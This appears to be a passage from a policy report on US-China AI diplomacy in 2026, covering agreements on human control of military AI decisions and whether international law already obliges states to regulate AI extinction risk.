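Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, the American name doesn't mean that the talks concern the systems S. 5493 would ban.

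Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help prepare for a treaty, because governments can't enforce a common limit until they agree how to measure it.

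The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither this understanding nor the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024 involves inspections, but if Bessent's account is right, the new one goes further, because the 2024 understanding covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

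Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, although he called for caution about the technology's few negative aspects. By 4 December neither government had announced any limit on training. Trump and Xi Jinping expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in the month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants them to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be a much smaller step than a ban, but it would test whether China and the United States can inspect each other at all.

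### Whether states already have a duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that the human right to life and the precautionary principle already require states to regulate AI. They see this duty as filling a gap left by the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, which does not specifically address the danger of human extinction.

The broader idea has some support. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that states must take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate. But scientists agree far more about the causes of climate change than about the chance that AI will kill everyone. A duty to take care also leaves governments a wide choice of methods, so a country could argue that it had complied by passing a transparency law like California's.

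The argument is weakest against China and the United States, where it matters most. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the right to life. The United States has ratified it but denies that it protects people outside American territory. Neither country accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so other states would struggle to bring a case against them. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. But in 1996 the court could not decide whether a state facing destruction could lawfully use nuclear weapons, so a clear opinion that developing superintelligence is illegal seems unlikely.
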